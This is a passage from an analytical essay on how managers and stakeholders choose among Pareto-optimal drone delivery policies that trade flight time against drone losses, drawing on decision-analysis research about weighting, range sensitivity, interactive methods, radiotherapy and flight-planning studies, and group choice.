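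None of these experiments tested whether an explanation can persuade people without informing them. The comparison of B with E shows how this could happen, since its figures are all correct but it leads the manager to the wrong policy. The company could test for this by writing two accurate explanations, one favouring B and one favouring C, and showing them to different dispatchers alongside the same table. If most dispatchers choose whichever policy their text favours, the wording is influencing the choice. To test whether explanations help people notice problems, the company could plant an error in a practice route, such as a path across a hospital's helicopter pad, and count how many dispatchers object with and without an explanation.

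## Stating a preference by weights, limits or comparisons

A dispatcher who understands how A, B and C differ can pick one. But a company with hundreds of routes may not want anyone to compare policies before every flight, so it might ask a manager for a preference once and have software apply it to every flight. The manager could give weights, rate or compare examples, set a limit, name a target, or describe a range of acceptable results. These methods can lead the same manager to different policies, and weights are the easiest to get wrong.

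### Why equal weights are not neutral

A manager with no firm view on what a drone is worth might give time and losses equal weight so as not to favour either. The effect of equal weights depends on the units used for losses. If the software adds minutes to the probability of loss, losing a drone counts the same as one minute. If it expresses losses as a percentage, losing a drone counts the same as 100 minutes, and if it expresses them per 1,000 flights, the same as 1,000 minutes. The software selects A in the first two cases and B in the third.

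Software often removes the units by normalising each objective, so that the best policy on the list scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Among A, B and C, times differ by at most 20 minutes and loss probabilities by at most 0.04. Equal weights therefore treat 20 minutes as equivalent to a 0.04 probability of losing a drone, or 500 minutes per loss (20 / 0.04). At that rate the software selects B.

Suppose the software then finds policy G, which flies at full speed in any weather, takes 18 minutes and loses one drone in five. G is on the Pareto front because no other policy is as fast, though hardly anyone would choose it. Adding G widens the time range to 22 minutes and the loss range to 0.19. Equal weights now imply a trade-off of 22 / 0.19, or about 116 minutes per loss, and the software selects A. Adding policy F, which waits for near-perfect weather and takes 120 minutes, has the opposite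 effect.

| Policies on the list | Time range (minutes) | Loss range | Implied minutes per loss | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0.040 | 500 | B |
| A, B, C, G | 22 | 0.190 | 116 | A |
| A, B, C, F | 100 | 0.041 | 2,439 | C |

The manager has given the same answer each time, but the company would lose about 20, 50 or 10 drones per 1,000 flights.

To keep the rate at 500 after G is added to the list, the manager would have to raise the weight on losses from 50% to about 81%. People rarely adjust this much. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, reports that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in a 1992 book, called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake". Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies 12 such mistakes and defines a value trade-off as how much more of one objective is needed to make up for achieving less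 of another, which a statement like "losses matter twice as much as time" does not specify.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives an example of how normalising can distort a weighted choice. A buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Normalising stretches the $200 difference across the whole price scale, so the cheapest car wins easily, even though the most expensive one has better fuel economy, performance and style.

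Monat's remedy is to take the ends of each scale from the chooser's experience instead of from the list. If the drone company's scales ran from 0 to 60 minutes and from 0 to 10% losses, equal weights would imply a rate of 600 minutes per loss whether or not the software found G. But whoever picks the ends still sets the rate. With scales of 0 to 40 minutes and 0 to 25% losses, the rate would be 160 minutes per loss, and A would be chosen.

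Irrelevant options can also affect people who never state a weight. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* reports a laboratory experiment in which the average participant was willing to pay around 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added. A wider range of prices apparently made a given price difference feel smaller. G could likewise make the gap in losses between A and B look minor. With equal weights, however, adding G cuts the implied value of a drone by 77%, a much larger change than the experiment found.

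### Better questions about weights

In *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, Morton and Fasolo (2009) regard direct questions about importance as meaningless and refuse to answer them. They prefer questions that mention amounts.

In swing weighting, the manager compares changes across the full range of each objective, such as cutting the trip from 40 minutes to 20 and cutting losses from 50 per 1,000 flights to 10. If the manager says the cut in losses matters twice as much, it is worth 40 minutes per flight, so the rate is 40 / 0.04, or 1,000 minutes per loss. In trade-off weighting, the manager gives the amount that makes two changes equal in value, such as how many extra minutes per flight would be worth accepting to cut losses from 50 to 20 per 1,000. An answer of 12 gives 12 / 0.03, or 400 minutes per loss.

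Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared the three approaches in two experiments. Monat lists Fischer's results on an index from 0 (people ignore the range) to 1 (they adjust fully). The results were 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swings and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also reports too little adjustment with both methods it tested.

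Whether a partial adjustment is enough depends on its size. With G on the list, a manager who moves the weight on losses a tenth of the way from 50% to 81% still gets A, because the new weight implies only 131 minutes per loss. Moving it halfway implies about 221 minutes per loss, which is just enough to get B.

The way the designer divides up the objectives also affects the weights. Morton and Fasolo describe a splitting bias, in which people give an objective more total weight after someone divides it into parts. If the company replaced "risk of loss" with "crashes" and "lost radio contact", its managers would probably give more weight to avoiding losses, even though their views hadn't changed.

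Trade-off questions also need checking. Baron asked 53 people how much more they would pay for a CD player to save an hour of travel, and how much longer they would travel to save $20. Answers to the first question implied that an hour was worth about $16, and answers to the second implied about $40. For a television that cost three times as much, the values were $29 and $76, although the hour was the same length. A company could therefore ask managers how much delay they would accept to save a drone and how many drones they would risk to save time, and ask both questions about short and long routes.

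If the answers pass such checks, trade-off questions suit a company that wants one openly stated rate for its whole fleet, because the answer is already a rate that others can see and dispute.

### Ratings and pairwise comparisons

Rating policies is easier for people. The manager scores a series of invented policies from 1 to 9, and the software finds the trade-off rate that best explains the scores. Baron once hoped that such ratings would give consistent trade-offs, but became more pessimistic after finding that people judge a saving as a proportion of the total. A manager might rate ten extra minutes as serious on a 20-minute trip and trivial on a two-hour one, even if a minute costs the company the same on both. Ratings are therefore more useful for learning which objectives people care about than for setting a rate.

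With pairwise comparisons, the manager only has to say which of two policies is better. Preferring B to both A and C puts the rate between 200 and 1,400 minutes per loss. The software can then ask about an invented pair, for instance whether 8 extra minutes per flight would be worth it to avoid 10 losses per 1,000. If the manager says yes, the rate is above 800; otherwise it is below. Four more such questions would narrow it to a range of less than 40 minutes. However, one careless early answer would limit all later questions to the wrong half of the range, so the software should repeat some questions in another form.

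Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues, in *Integrating operators’ preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles*, use comparisons to give a drone its operator's priorities before a mission. They argue that operators usually can't set the parameters of a preference model directly, because this requires a thorough understanding of the model. Instead, the software shows the operator two possible actions, such as landing or skipping a waypoint, and the operator says which is better. The software updates the model after each answer and selects another pair.

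Their model counts how many minimum standards each action meets and breaks ties with a stricter set of standards, instead of using an exchange rate. In their example, a high-risk action that leaves 55% of the energy and brings the mission to 90% beats a low-risk action that leaves more energy but brings the mission to only 20%. The high-risk action wins because it meets every minimum, including the one for progress, which the low-risk action misses. An operator can follow and audit this reasoning. But the model ignores how much better an action does than a standard requires, so if the standard allows a loss of 2% of drones, losing 1.9% would count the same as losing 1.1%.

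Comparisons suit people who know the operation well but are uncomfortable with numbers. Morton and Fasolo mention early findings consistent with this, in which numerate people found numerical scoring easier, while people who were verbally fluent but less numerate managed better with verbal scoring.

### Limits and targets

A limit on one objective requires only one number. It works best when that number comes from outside, for example from a regulator or the capacity of a battery. If the manager has to make it up, the software should show how much time tightening the limit would add. At a limit of 2.5% losses, the best randomised policy mixes A and B, and tightening the limit slightly adds 200 minutes for each loss averted. At 1.5%, it mixes B and C, and tightening the limit slightly adds 1,400 minutes for each loss averted. A manager who would never accept 1,400 extra minutes to save a drone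 has set the limit too low.

An aspiration level sets a target for every objective, and the targets may be impossible to meet together. For example, the manager might ask for 32 minutes and 1.4% losses, which no policy achieves. A common rule is to measure each shortfall as a share of the objective's range and select the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Among the fixed policies, E misses the time target by 2 minutes, or 10% of the range, B misses the loss target by 0.6 percentage points, or 15%, and C misses the time target by 8 minutes, or 40%. The rule selects E because its largest shortfall is the smallest.

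No weighting of time and losses would have selected E, so targets are useful when the company insists on fixed policies. But targets still have the scaling problem. With G on the list, B's shortfall shrinks to about 3% of the loss range, and the same target selects B.

The manager can also treat a target as a first guess and revise it after seeing the result. *Developing a set of scales to assess interactive multiobjective optimisation methods* (Tulenvuo, 2024) describes two other ways to search. In NIMBUS, the chooser starts from a Pareto-optimal option, says which objectives should improve and which may get worse, and can also request options between any two others. NAUTILUS starts from a result that is bad on every objective and improves them all at each step, so the chooser never has to give anything up. Its designers wanted to stop people from anchoring on the first good option they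 see.

For the drone, NAUTILUS would start at 40 minutes and 5% losses. A step halfway towards B improves both, to 33 minutes and 3.5%. But A loses more than 3.5% of drones and C takes more than 33 minutes, so the step rules out both unless the chooser goes back. The chooser made a trade-off by picking the direction, though it didn't feel like one because both figures improved.

Interactive search suits a single important decision by someone with the time and authority to explore. Tulenvuo notes that it takes more effort than stating a preference in advance, but is less complicated than studying a whole Pareto front. There is little evidence on which method works best. Tulenvuo found no validated questionnaire for comparing them, and used data from 164 participants to build separate scales for mental load, satisfaction and decision support. Scores on the three scales were only weakly related,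 so a method that people enjoy may not help them decide.

### An acceptable region instead of an optimum

A manager may know which results are acceptable without knowing which is best. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the user specify a convex region of acceptable average results, which they call an aspiration set. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges, in any combination, for at most one euro each.

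The drone company might accept any policy that averages at most 35 minutes and 3% losses. B, D and E all qualify. Since the software no longer has to minimise time or losses, it is free to choose among them by another criterion, such as picking D because it passes over 10 homes instead of 400. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make an agent more cautious, because they worry that an agent that maximises a badly specified objective may take extreme or nonsensical actions.

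Their algorithm starts from a few reference policies and calculates what each would achieve from every state. With two objectives, it needs three reference policies, whose results form a triangle. It can meet any aspiration set that overlaps this triangle. At each step, the agent draws an action at random from a suitable mix. It then works out which future results would keep the overall average inside the aspiration set, and makes those its aspiration for the next state. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model.

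The guarantee covers averages, so individual flights can still fall far outside the region. The method also assumes that the system never returns to an earlier state. Waiting on the windy roof breaks this assumption, because the drone may be in the same state ten minutes later. The company would have to add the number of waits to the state and cap it.

An acceptable region suits a company that knows which outcomes it would accept but doubts that its objectives cover everything it cares about. However, the software may pick a dominated policy. If noise did not matter, flying D instead of B would waste 4 minutes per flight and 10 drones per 1,000 flights.

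### Weights known only within a range

Software can also infer the weights behind a user's choice. In *Preference-Optimal Multi-Metric Weighting for Parallel Coordinate Plots*, Mori, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve to the Pareto front, let the user select a point and calculate the weights from the slope there. A curve of the type they use passes exactly through A, B and C, and its slope at B is 560 minutes per loss. But the drone's front has a corner at B, and someone who values a drone at 250 or 1,300 minutes would also choose B, so the precise figure of 560 comes from the fitted curve rather than the user's preference.

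Chen, Parker and colleagues represent uncertainty about the weights with interval weights, which give each objective a lowest and a highest weight. For their rescue robot, the weight on distance can be between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight on fire zones between 0.5 and 0.9. Because the two must add up to 1, they can range only from 0.5 each to 0.2 for distance and 0.8 for fire zones. This means accepting between one and four extra blocks for each fire zone avoided. With equal weights, the best route averages 6.66 blocks and 1.12 fire zones. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it averages 8.89 blocks and no fire zones.

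The software then computes a multi-strategy, a plan that can leave several actions open in the same state. Whichever open actions the robot takes, its expected distance stays between 6.66 and 8.89 blocks and its expected number of fire zones between 0 and 1.12. If fire spreads across one road, the robot can take another open road without a new calculation.

Chen and colleagues choose which actions to leave open with a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each action in each state records whether the action is open. Other variables track the lowest and highest expected total of each objective that the open actions allow from each state. The program minimises the number of closed actions while keeping the totals at the start within their bounds. For the rescue robot, the program had 15 yes-or-no variables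 and took less than a second to solve.

Running times for larger models varied widely on a laptop. For a surveillance drone with 113,901 states, the largest model in the published results, the program took 15 seconds with narrow weight intervals and 44 seconds with wide ones. The narrow intervals left a choice of actions in one state, while the wide ones left a choice in 5,996 states. A scheduling model with 57,086 states took longer with narrow intervals (132.5 seconds) than with wide ones (14.6 seconds). For a model of team formation with only 12,475 states, the program reached the one-hour time limit with both narrow and wide intervals.

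The bounds apply to each objective separately, so they are looser than they look. If the drone company's interval covered both B and C, the software would accept any policy that takes 26 to 40 minutes and loses 1% to 2% of drones. It would therefore accept a policy that takes 39 minutes and loses 1.9%, although E is better on both objectives.

Chen and colleagues also tested their approach on 100 people recruited online. The task was to guide a robot across a grid along a short, safe route while collecting packages. Participants stated their preferences in four ways: entering percentages, rating each objective's importance, comparing objectives by name, and comparing routes that were each best on one objective. The software combined each person's four sets of weights into an interval.

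On three maps, participants then saw a plan built from their own answers beside an arbitrary plan that did not fit them. They preferred their own plan 63% of the time (71%, 59% and 60% on the individual maps) and rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. Choosing at random would give 50%, so this is a modest success against a weak alternative. A plan built from the same sensible weights for everyone might have done as well. The study also can't show which of the four methods worked best, because it pooled the answers from all four.

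When participants compared a multi-strategy with a single plan, they judged the multi-strategy more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but had no significant preference for it overall. The 56% result is less reliable because the statistical test treated each person's three answers as if they came from three different people.

Participants in the study compared two plans at a time and never chose from a Pareto front, so they might have preferred another plan to the one built from their answers. A company could test for such a mismatch by asking its managers for weights, showing them the front a week later, and counting how often they pick the policy that their weights select.

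### Preferences that form during questioning

If four methods produce four sets of weights for the same person, that person may not have had a settled preference to measure. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that preferences depend on context and that people often work them out when they choose. Morton and Fasolo cite Paul Slovic's 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference* for the finding that answers to the same underlying question can vary dramatically with its context.

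They also describe an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and one with more social contact. Among people who imagined leaving an isolated job with a very short commute, 70% chose the shorter commute, compared with 33% of those who imagined leaving a sociable job with a long commute. Likewise, a manager may see B as a delay if the fleet now flies A, but as a danger if the fleet now flies C.

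The answers still have value, because people can examine a preference they formed during questioning and decide whether to stand by it. In health studies that Baron describes, participants adjusted their inconsistent answers without serious objections, and different measures of their preferences then tended to agree more closely. Baron quotes a textbook explanation by Keeney and Howard Raiffa that people usually feel less sure of some answers than of others, so they can revise the doubtful ones without giving up anything they strongly believe.

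For the drone manager, this means working out what the weights imply in practice. With G on the list, equal weights imply that losing one drone is as bad as 116 minutes of delay. At $10 per minute of delay, that values a $6,000 drone at about $1,160. A manager who sees this figure will probably withdraw the equal weights.

Acceptance is weaker evidence than rejection. A manager who sees only B and a rate of 500 may well endorse it, but might have endorsed C and a rate of 2,439 if F had been on the list. The company should therefore show the manager both results and ask for a reason to reject one.

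## How operators choose between risk and performance

A manager who endorses whichever policy is on the screen may be new to the question, and people who weigh risk against speed for a living might choose more consistently. No published experiment seems to have tested this by having trained operators choose from a Pareto front of formally verified policies. Feng and colleagues modelled a drone operator instead of testing one, and Khannoussi and colleagues demonstrated their preference-following drone in a simulator. Chen, Parker and colleagues studied online participants, who never chose from a front.

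The closest evidence comes from doctors who plan radiation treatment, airline pilots who reroute flights, and students who supervise simulated drones.

### Radiotherapy

A radiotherapy plan should give the tumour a high dose and the organs around it a low one. *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (2013) identifies this trade-off, rather than computing time, as the main difficulty. In a hard case, the physician tells a planner what the plan should achieve, the planner tries to produce it, and they repeat this until the physician is satisfied. With multi-criteria software, someone instead picks a plan from a computed Pareto front.

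*Improved Planning Time and Plan Quality Through Multicriteria Optimization for Intensity-Modulated Radiotherapy* (Craft, Hong and colleagues, 2011) compared multi-criteria planning with standard planning for ten patients, five with brain tumours and five with pancreatic cancer. Average planning time fell from 135 minutes with the standard method to 12 with the multi-criteria one. Physicians' average time rose from 4.8 minutes to 8.6, presumably because they now made the trade-offs themselves instead of commenting on a planner's attempts. When the physicians compared the two plans for each patient weeks later, without knowing which method had produced which, they preferred the multi-criteria plan in all ten cases.

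Maree, Luong and colleagues (2019) studied this choice in *Evaluation of bi-objective treatment planning for high-dose-rate prostate brachytherapy*. In brachytherapy, doctors place a radioactive source inside the body through thin tubes and control the dose by how long it stays at each position. For each of 18 past patients, the team computed hundreds of plans, picked five from across the Pareto front and added the plan the hospital had used. Three physicians judged all six without knowing their origin. In 53 of 54 choices, the physician preferred a computed plan.

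This result is weaker evidence about trade-offs than it seems. Five of the six plans were computed, so picking at random would have selected a computed plan about 45 times. For every patient, the software had also found plans that beat the hospital's plan on both objectives. Software can therefore reject the hospital's plan without a person, just as it can reject D.

The objectives contained a value judgement. The hospital has separate dose limits for the bladder, rectum and urethra, and Maree and colleagues combined them by scoring each plan on whichever limit it met by the smallest margin. If that limit is the urethra's, a lower dose to the rectum does not improve the score. This kept the Pareto front two-dimensional and easy to plot, but it also fixed the trade-off between organs before any physician saw a plan.

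The hospital later put the software into use, and Barten, Pieters and colleagues (2023) followed the first 14 patients in *Towards artificial intelligence-based automated treatment planning in clinical practice*. The staff first shortlisted five plans per patient. After three patients, they decided that the extra plans caused delay without improving the comparison, so they cut the shortlist to three. Planning took a median of 42 minutes, with 16 spent computing and selecting plans and 26 on steps that the team called undesirable. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* credits the system with saving time, but the staff used it for all 14 patients, so its planning times can only be compared with those from earlier practice.

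In 13 of the 14 cases, the staff adjusted the chosen plan by hand. The software had found plans that met every limit in the protocol for all 14 patients, yet four of the final plans violated at least one. In one, only 46% of the base of the seminal vesicles, glands next to the prostate, received the intended dose, although the protocol required 95%. The doctors may have had good reasons, since in eight cases they considered the tumour's location, which the two objectives did not include. But after the adjustments, the computed figures no longer described the treatment the patient received. A dispatcher who picks B and then moves a waypoint would likewise be flying a policy that nobody has verified, so the software should recompute its figures before takeoff.

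Other blinded comparisons have had mixed results. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists rated all nine multi-criteria plans above the plans their clinic had approved. In *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, physicians explored the fronts and made the plans themselves, then later compared them blind with the clinic's ordinary plans. For ten prostate patients, the physician who had made the plans preferred them in two cases and the clinic's in six, with no preference in the other two. A second physician, who had not helped make the plans, preferred the multi-criteria plans in five cases and the clinic's in three. Most of these preferences were slight, and the doctors considered every plan acceptable. With so few patients, the results could be due to chance, but they raise the possibility that someone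 can choose a plan from a front and then not prefer it when they see it again unlabelled.

People also don't need to explore anything to choose the computed plan. In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*, software produced plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer without human guidance, and clinicians selected its plan over the manual one in 97% of cases.

### Disagreement between clinicians

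*Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment* measured disagreement within one hospital department. Five oncologists and four medical physicists scored 65 plans from 1 to 7. A typical pair of scorers gave the same score to only 27.7% of the plans. One oncologist and one physicist scored all the plans twice. The oncologist gave the same score both times to 52.3% of the plans, and the physicist to 40.0%. Agreement was no better within a profession than between professions.

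The scorers agreed much more about which plans were acceptable. A typical pair agreed on 78.5% of plans, and the two people who repeated the exercise matched their own earlier answers on 96.9% and 86.2%. Chance explains part of the increase, since two people who each accepted 80% of plans at random would agree on 68%. Still, if dispatchers are like these clinicians, the drone company can expect them to agree more readily on which policies to rule out than on which is best. That favours asking them for an acceptable region rather than an optimum.

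Radiotherapy differs from the drone's case in ways that limit the comparison. A physician looks at a map of the dose in a patient's body and chooses among many slightly different plans. The objectives are doses, which stand in for the chance of a cure or an injury. The dispatcher chooses among three very different policies, using a table that gives the probability of the harm itself. The time savings and the habit of adjusting the chosen plan would probably carry over to the drone's case, since neither depends on what the objectives measure. The amount of disagreement might not, because clinicians can disagree about what a dose will do to a patient as well as about how much it matters.

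### A poor suggestion in flight planning

Airline pilots weigh time and fuel against bad weather. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to replan four flights that had run into storms. Every pilot could sketch routes on a map and have a computer calculate the time and fuel. Ten pilots had only this tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and automatically received a suggested route at the start.

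On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested a poor route. It passed between two severe thunderstorms that could merge, because the computer treated the forecast as certain. Of the ten pilots who automatically received the suggestion, four chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and one of the ten who had only the map. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four versus one about three times in ten. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a suggestion influences people, but the pilots thought aloud as they worked, and their remarks show how that influence can occur.

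Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, more than in either of the other groups, so they did not accept the computer's suggestion blindly. Several drew a western route but rejected it because it had moderate turbulence near the end. This left the computer's route, which they took without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

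A dispatcher could choose B in the same way. Suppose the software recommends B, and the dispatcher rejects C because some trips take 50 minutes. B is then the only policy left that seems reasonable, and nobody has asked whether its 2% depends on a doubtful estimate of the wind between the buildings. Verification would not catch a bad estimate because, as in the pilots' case, the fault would be in an input. Calling the policy "verified" might even discourage the dispatcher from questioning the estimate.

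Pilots without suggestions made other mistakes. On the second flight, four of the ten who had only the map chose a southern detour that took about 8 minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than the northern one. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who had the computer's help, 19 went north. On the third flight, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm that used 24% more fuel than the sensible alternative. A verified front provides the results of the computer's search without a recommendation. The company could therefore list A, B and C without marking any of them as recommended, at least until the dispatcher has made a provisional choice.

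The fourth flight is the closest case in these studies to the choice between B and C. An isolated storm lay near Dallas. Passing north of it saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving that way. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route. Layton and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots valued safety differently or made different predictions about the storm. A verified table would partly separate these explanations, because dispatchers who all accept that B loses 2% of drones and C loses 1% agree on the odds, though they can still disagree about what a drone is worth.

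### Changing the objectives during a mission

An operator who supervises several vehicles has less time to think about each plan. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) put 30 students and researchers in charge of four simulated vehicles that had to find targets, track them and destroy hostile ones. The software proposed schedules, and a display showed each proposal next to the current schedule and the operator's modified version.

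One group worked with fixed objectives. A second could prioritize one of five objectives, such as covering ground or saving fuel, and a third could select any combination of the five. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, and in one of them the orders changed every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, but participants who could tick several objectives rated their own performance and confidence highest. A company relying on these self-ratings would have wrongly concluded that this group performed better. These participants may, however, have understood the mission better, since they answered questions about it more accurately than the other groups.

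Participants who could pick only one priority changed it 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for those who could pick more than one. When ordered to search for targets, they found more in the first five minutes than the other groups did. Three of them destroyed a hostile target when their orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching made errors more likely.

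They also describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues in which six people were told to plan short drone missions with high target value. By those two measures, participants made the best plans when they could not change the software's objectives. When they could, they also considered risk and distance, and they later said they had set their own risk tolerance. Whether their plans were worse depends on whether the instructions had left out something important. The drone company would face the same problem if it judged dispatchers by delivery time while they were choosing C to protect the drones.

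The number of decisions also matters. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports that frequent prompts to consider a new plan can overload operators and lower overall system performance. Good charts may save some time, since 12 participants in Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2015), *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status*, read a plan's status faster from bar charts than from pie charts. But a better chart won't help much if the software recomputes the front whenever the wind changes and asks for a decision each time. These findings don't depend on how the plans were made, so they should apply to verified policies too. The company could let dispatchers choose once per shift and interrupt them only when their policy is no longer on the front.

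### Choosing a policy and naming a price

None of these studies compared operators' choices with the exchange rates between risk and performance that they would have stated. Psychologists have made that comparison for other kinds of choices. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) told people that about 600 people died each year in traffic accidents in Israel, and described two safety programmes. One would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 a year at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% chose the programme that would save more lives.

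Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the two programmes equally good. Judging by those amounts, only 4% would have preferred the more expensive programme at its actual price. That programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 per life. Two thirds of the participants who chose between the programmes acted as if a life were worth at least that much, but nearly all of those who filled in a cost implied that it was worth less.

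The prominence effect is people's tendency to choose the option that is better on the attribute they consider more important, but to give that attribute less weight when they have to set an amount. Slovic had found a related pattern in 1975. He asked people to adjust pairs of options until both were equally attractive, and later had them choose between the two. They mostly chose the option that was better on the more important attribute, rather than splitting about evenly as might be expected. One explanation is that superiority on the more important attribute is an easy reason to give when a choice is otherwise close. Another is that setting an amount makes people think in quantities, so they consider both attributes.

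For the drone, losses are probably the more important attribute. Suppose the company asks a manager how long C could take and still be as good as B, and the manager says 32 minutes. That is 6 minutes more than B for 10 fewer losses per 1,000 flights, or 600 minutes per loss avoided. C takes 40 minutes, so by this answer it is clearly too slow. But the same manager, looking at the table of A, B and C, might reason that safety comes first and pick C, which implies a rate of at least 1,400 minutes per loss avoided. There would be no such conflict between A and B, because the manager would choose B whether using the stated rate or putting safety first.

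The company could end up flying B if it sets a rate by asking managers trade-off questions, and C if it lets them pick from the list, even though their views are the same. The effect should carry over to verified policies, because the traffic problem had the same form, with two options each described by two numbers, one of them a harm. It may be weaker when the harm is the loss of a $6,000 drone rather than a human life, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who make such choices routinely.

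### Small probabilities in a table and in experience

When people read small probabilities, such as those in the company's table, they often treat them as larger than they are. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. The average loss is the same, but 83% preferred the certain loss.

Tversky and Kahneman later fitted a curve to the choices of 25 graduate students, in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). For losses, it replaces a probability *p* with the weight

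*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

| Policy | Time (minutes) | Stated probability of loss | Weight given to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.050 | 0.111 |
| B | 26 | 0.020 | 0.062 |
| C | 40 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Someone using these weights would switch from A to B when a drone was worth about 120 minutes instead of 200, and from B to C at about 620 minutes instead of 1,400. For example, a manager who values a drone at 700 minutes would choose C, even though B is the better choice at that value.

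Learning the odds from experience can make people more willing to risk a rare, large loss. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues let some students read the odds, while others learned them by clicking on two buttons and seeing the results. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had clicked. The second group typically clicked only about 15 times across both buttons before choosing, so many rarely or never saw the large loss. With seven clicks on the risky button, the chance of never seeing it is 48%.

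Dispatchers learn about losses in a similar way. After 30 flights, the chance that no drone has been lost is 21% under A, 55% under B and 74% under C. Even after 100 flights under each policy, there is about a 40% chance that C will have lost at least as many drones as B. A dispatcher who has had a month without losses may therefore see little point in C's long waits, while a manager who has only read the table insists on them, even though both value a drone equally. A recent crash could make the dispatcher more willing to accept the waits.

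These experiments involved a single decision with small or imaginary stakes, while the drone company is choosing for thousands of flights. The company can therefore replace the percentages with total losses and total flight time, which leaves no small probability for a manager to misjudge. The manager may still pick C simply because it loses the fewest drones.

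## Choosing for several stakeholders

Suppose a dispatcher earns a bonus for fast deliveries, and lost drones crash among the 400 homes under the route. The dispatcher will pick A, the fastest policy, although it loses 30 more drones per 1,000 flights than B does. That choice implies a rate of at most 200 minutes of delivery time per lost drone. But the dispatcher bears none of the added risk, so the figure measures only how much risk one person will impose on others.

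The front also doesn't show how the risk is spread. One route might pass over a different street each day, and another over the same 20 homes every time. Both could have the same time and losses as B. Telling them apart would require a separate objective for each street, which is far too many for a useful front.

Stakeholders may also judge the same policy over different periods. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making*, give the example of commuters, some of whom need to stay within a monthly budget and be on time on at least 75% of days, while others cannot be late on any day. The dispatcher resembles the first group, because the bonus depends on an average. A family whose roof is hit by a drone is closer to the second group, because the 49 flights that landed safely do nothing to offset the damage.

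### A mandated chooser or a vote

The company could hand the choice to someone with a mandate, such as an aviation regulator or an elected council. This removes the dispatcher's conflict of interest and leaves one body that can publish an exchange rate and be held accountable for it. But the regulator may know little about what the residents want, or may listen mostly to the company.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue that the people a system affects should have a say at every stage of its development, starting with whether to build it, though they accept that regulators or advocacy groups may have to represent the public on technical questions. They also want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council advised by experts, to decide how much weight each group gets. By this standard, residents who may only choose among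 A, B and C are consulted too late, because the company has already decided to fly drones over them and to leave noise out of the objectives.

The residents could vote on the policies directly. If everyone votes according to a fixed exchange rate, the favourite of the person whose rate is in the middle beats each of the other policies in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60 of 100 voters order parcels and would accept fewer than 200 minutes of delay to avoid a crash, while the other 40 live under the route and would accept more than 1,400. A then beats both B and C by 60 votes to 40. Voting doesn't account for how much each person stands to lose, and the result depends on who may take part, since C would win if only the 40 people under the route could vote.

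Deliberation might produce a better answer than either, because people who talk before they vote can change the list of options. Someone might ask about D, the river route that the software deleted. But consultation can also be for show, which some researchers call "participation washing". *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) reviews this criticism, along with the complaint that many projects collect people's preferences once and never build them into the decisions. A simple test of the drone company's consultation is whether the company would have to fly C if the residents chose it.

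Vineis and colleagues' framework gives each stakeholder a function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. The software then applies several rules for reaching a compromise and ranks the rules on measures that the user selects. This makes the compromise explicit and easy to inspect, but whoever selects the measures strongly influences the result. The common scale is also a value judgement, because if everyone's worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1, a late lunch for the customer counts as much as a crash for the resident.

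### The Nash bargaining solution

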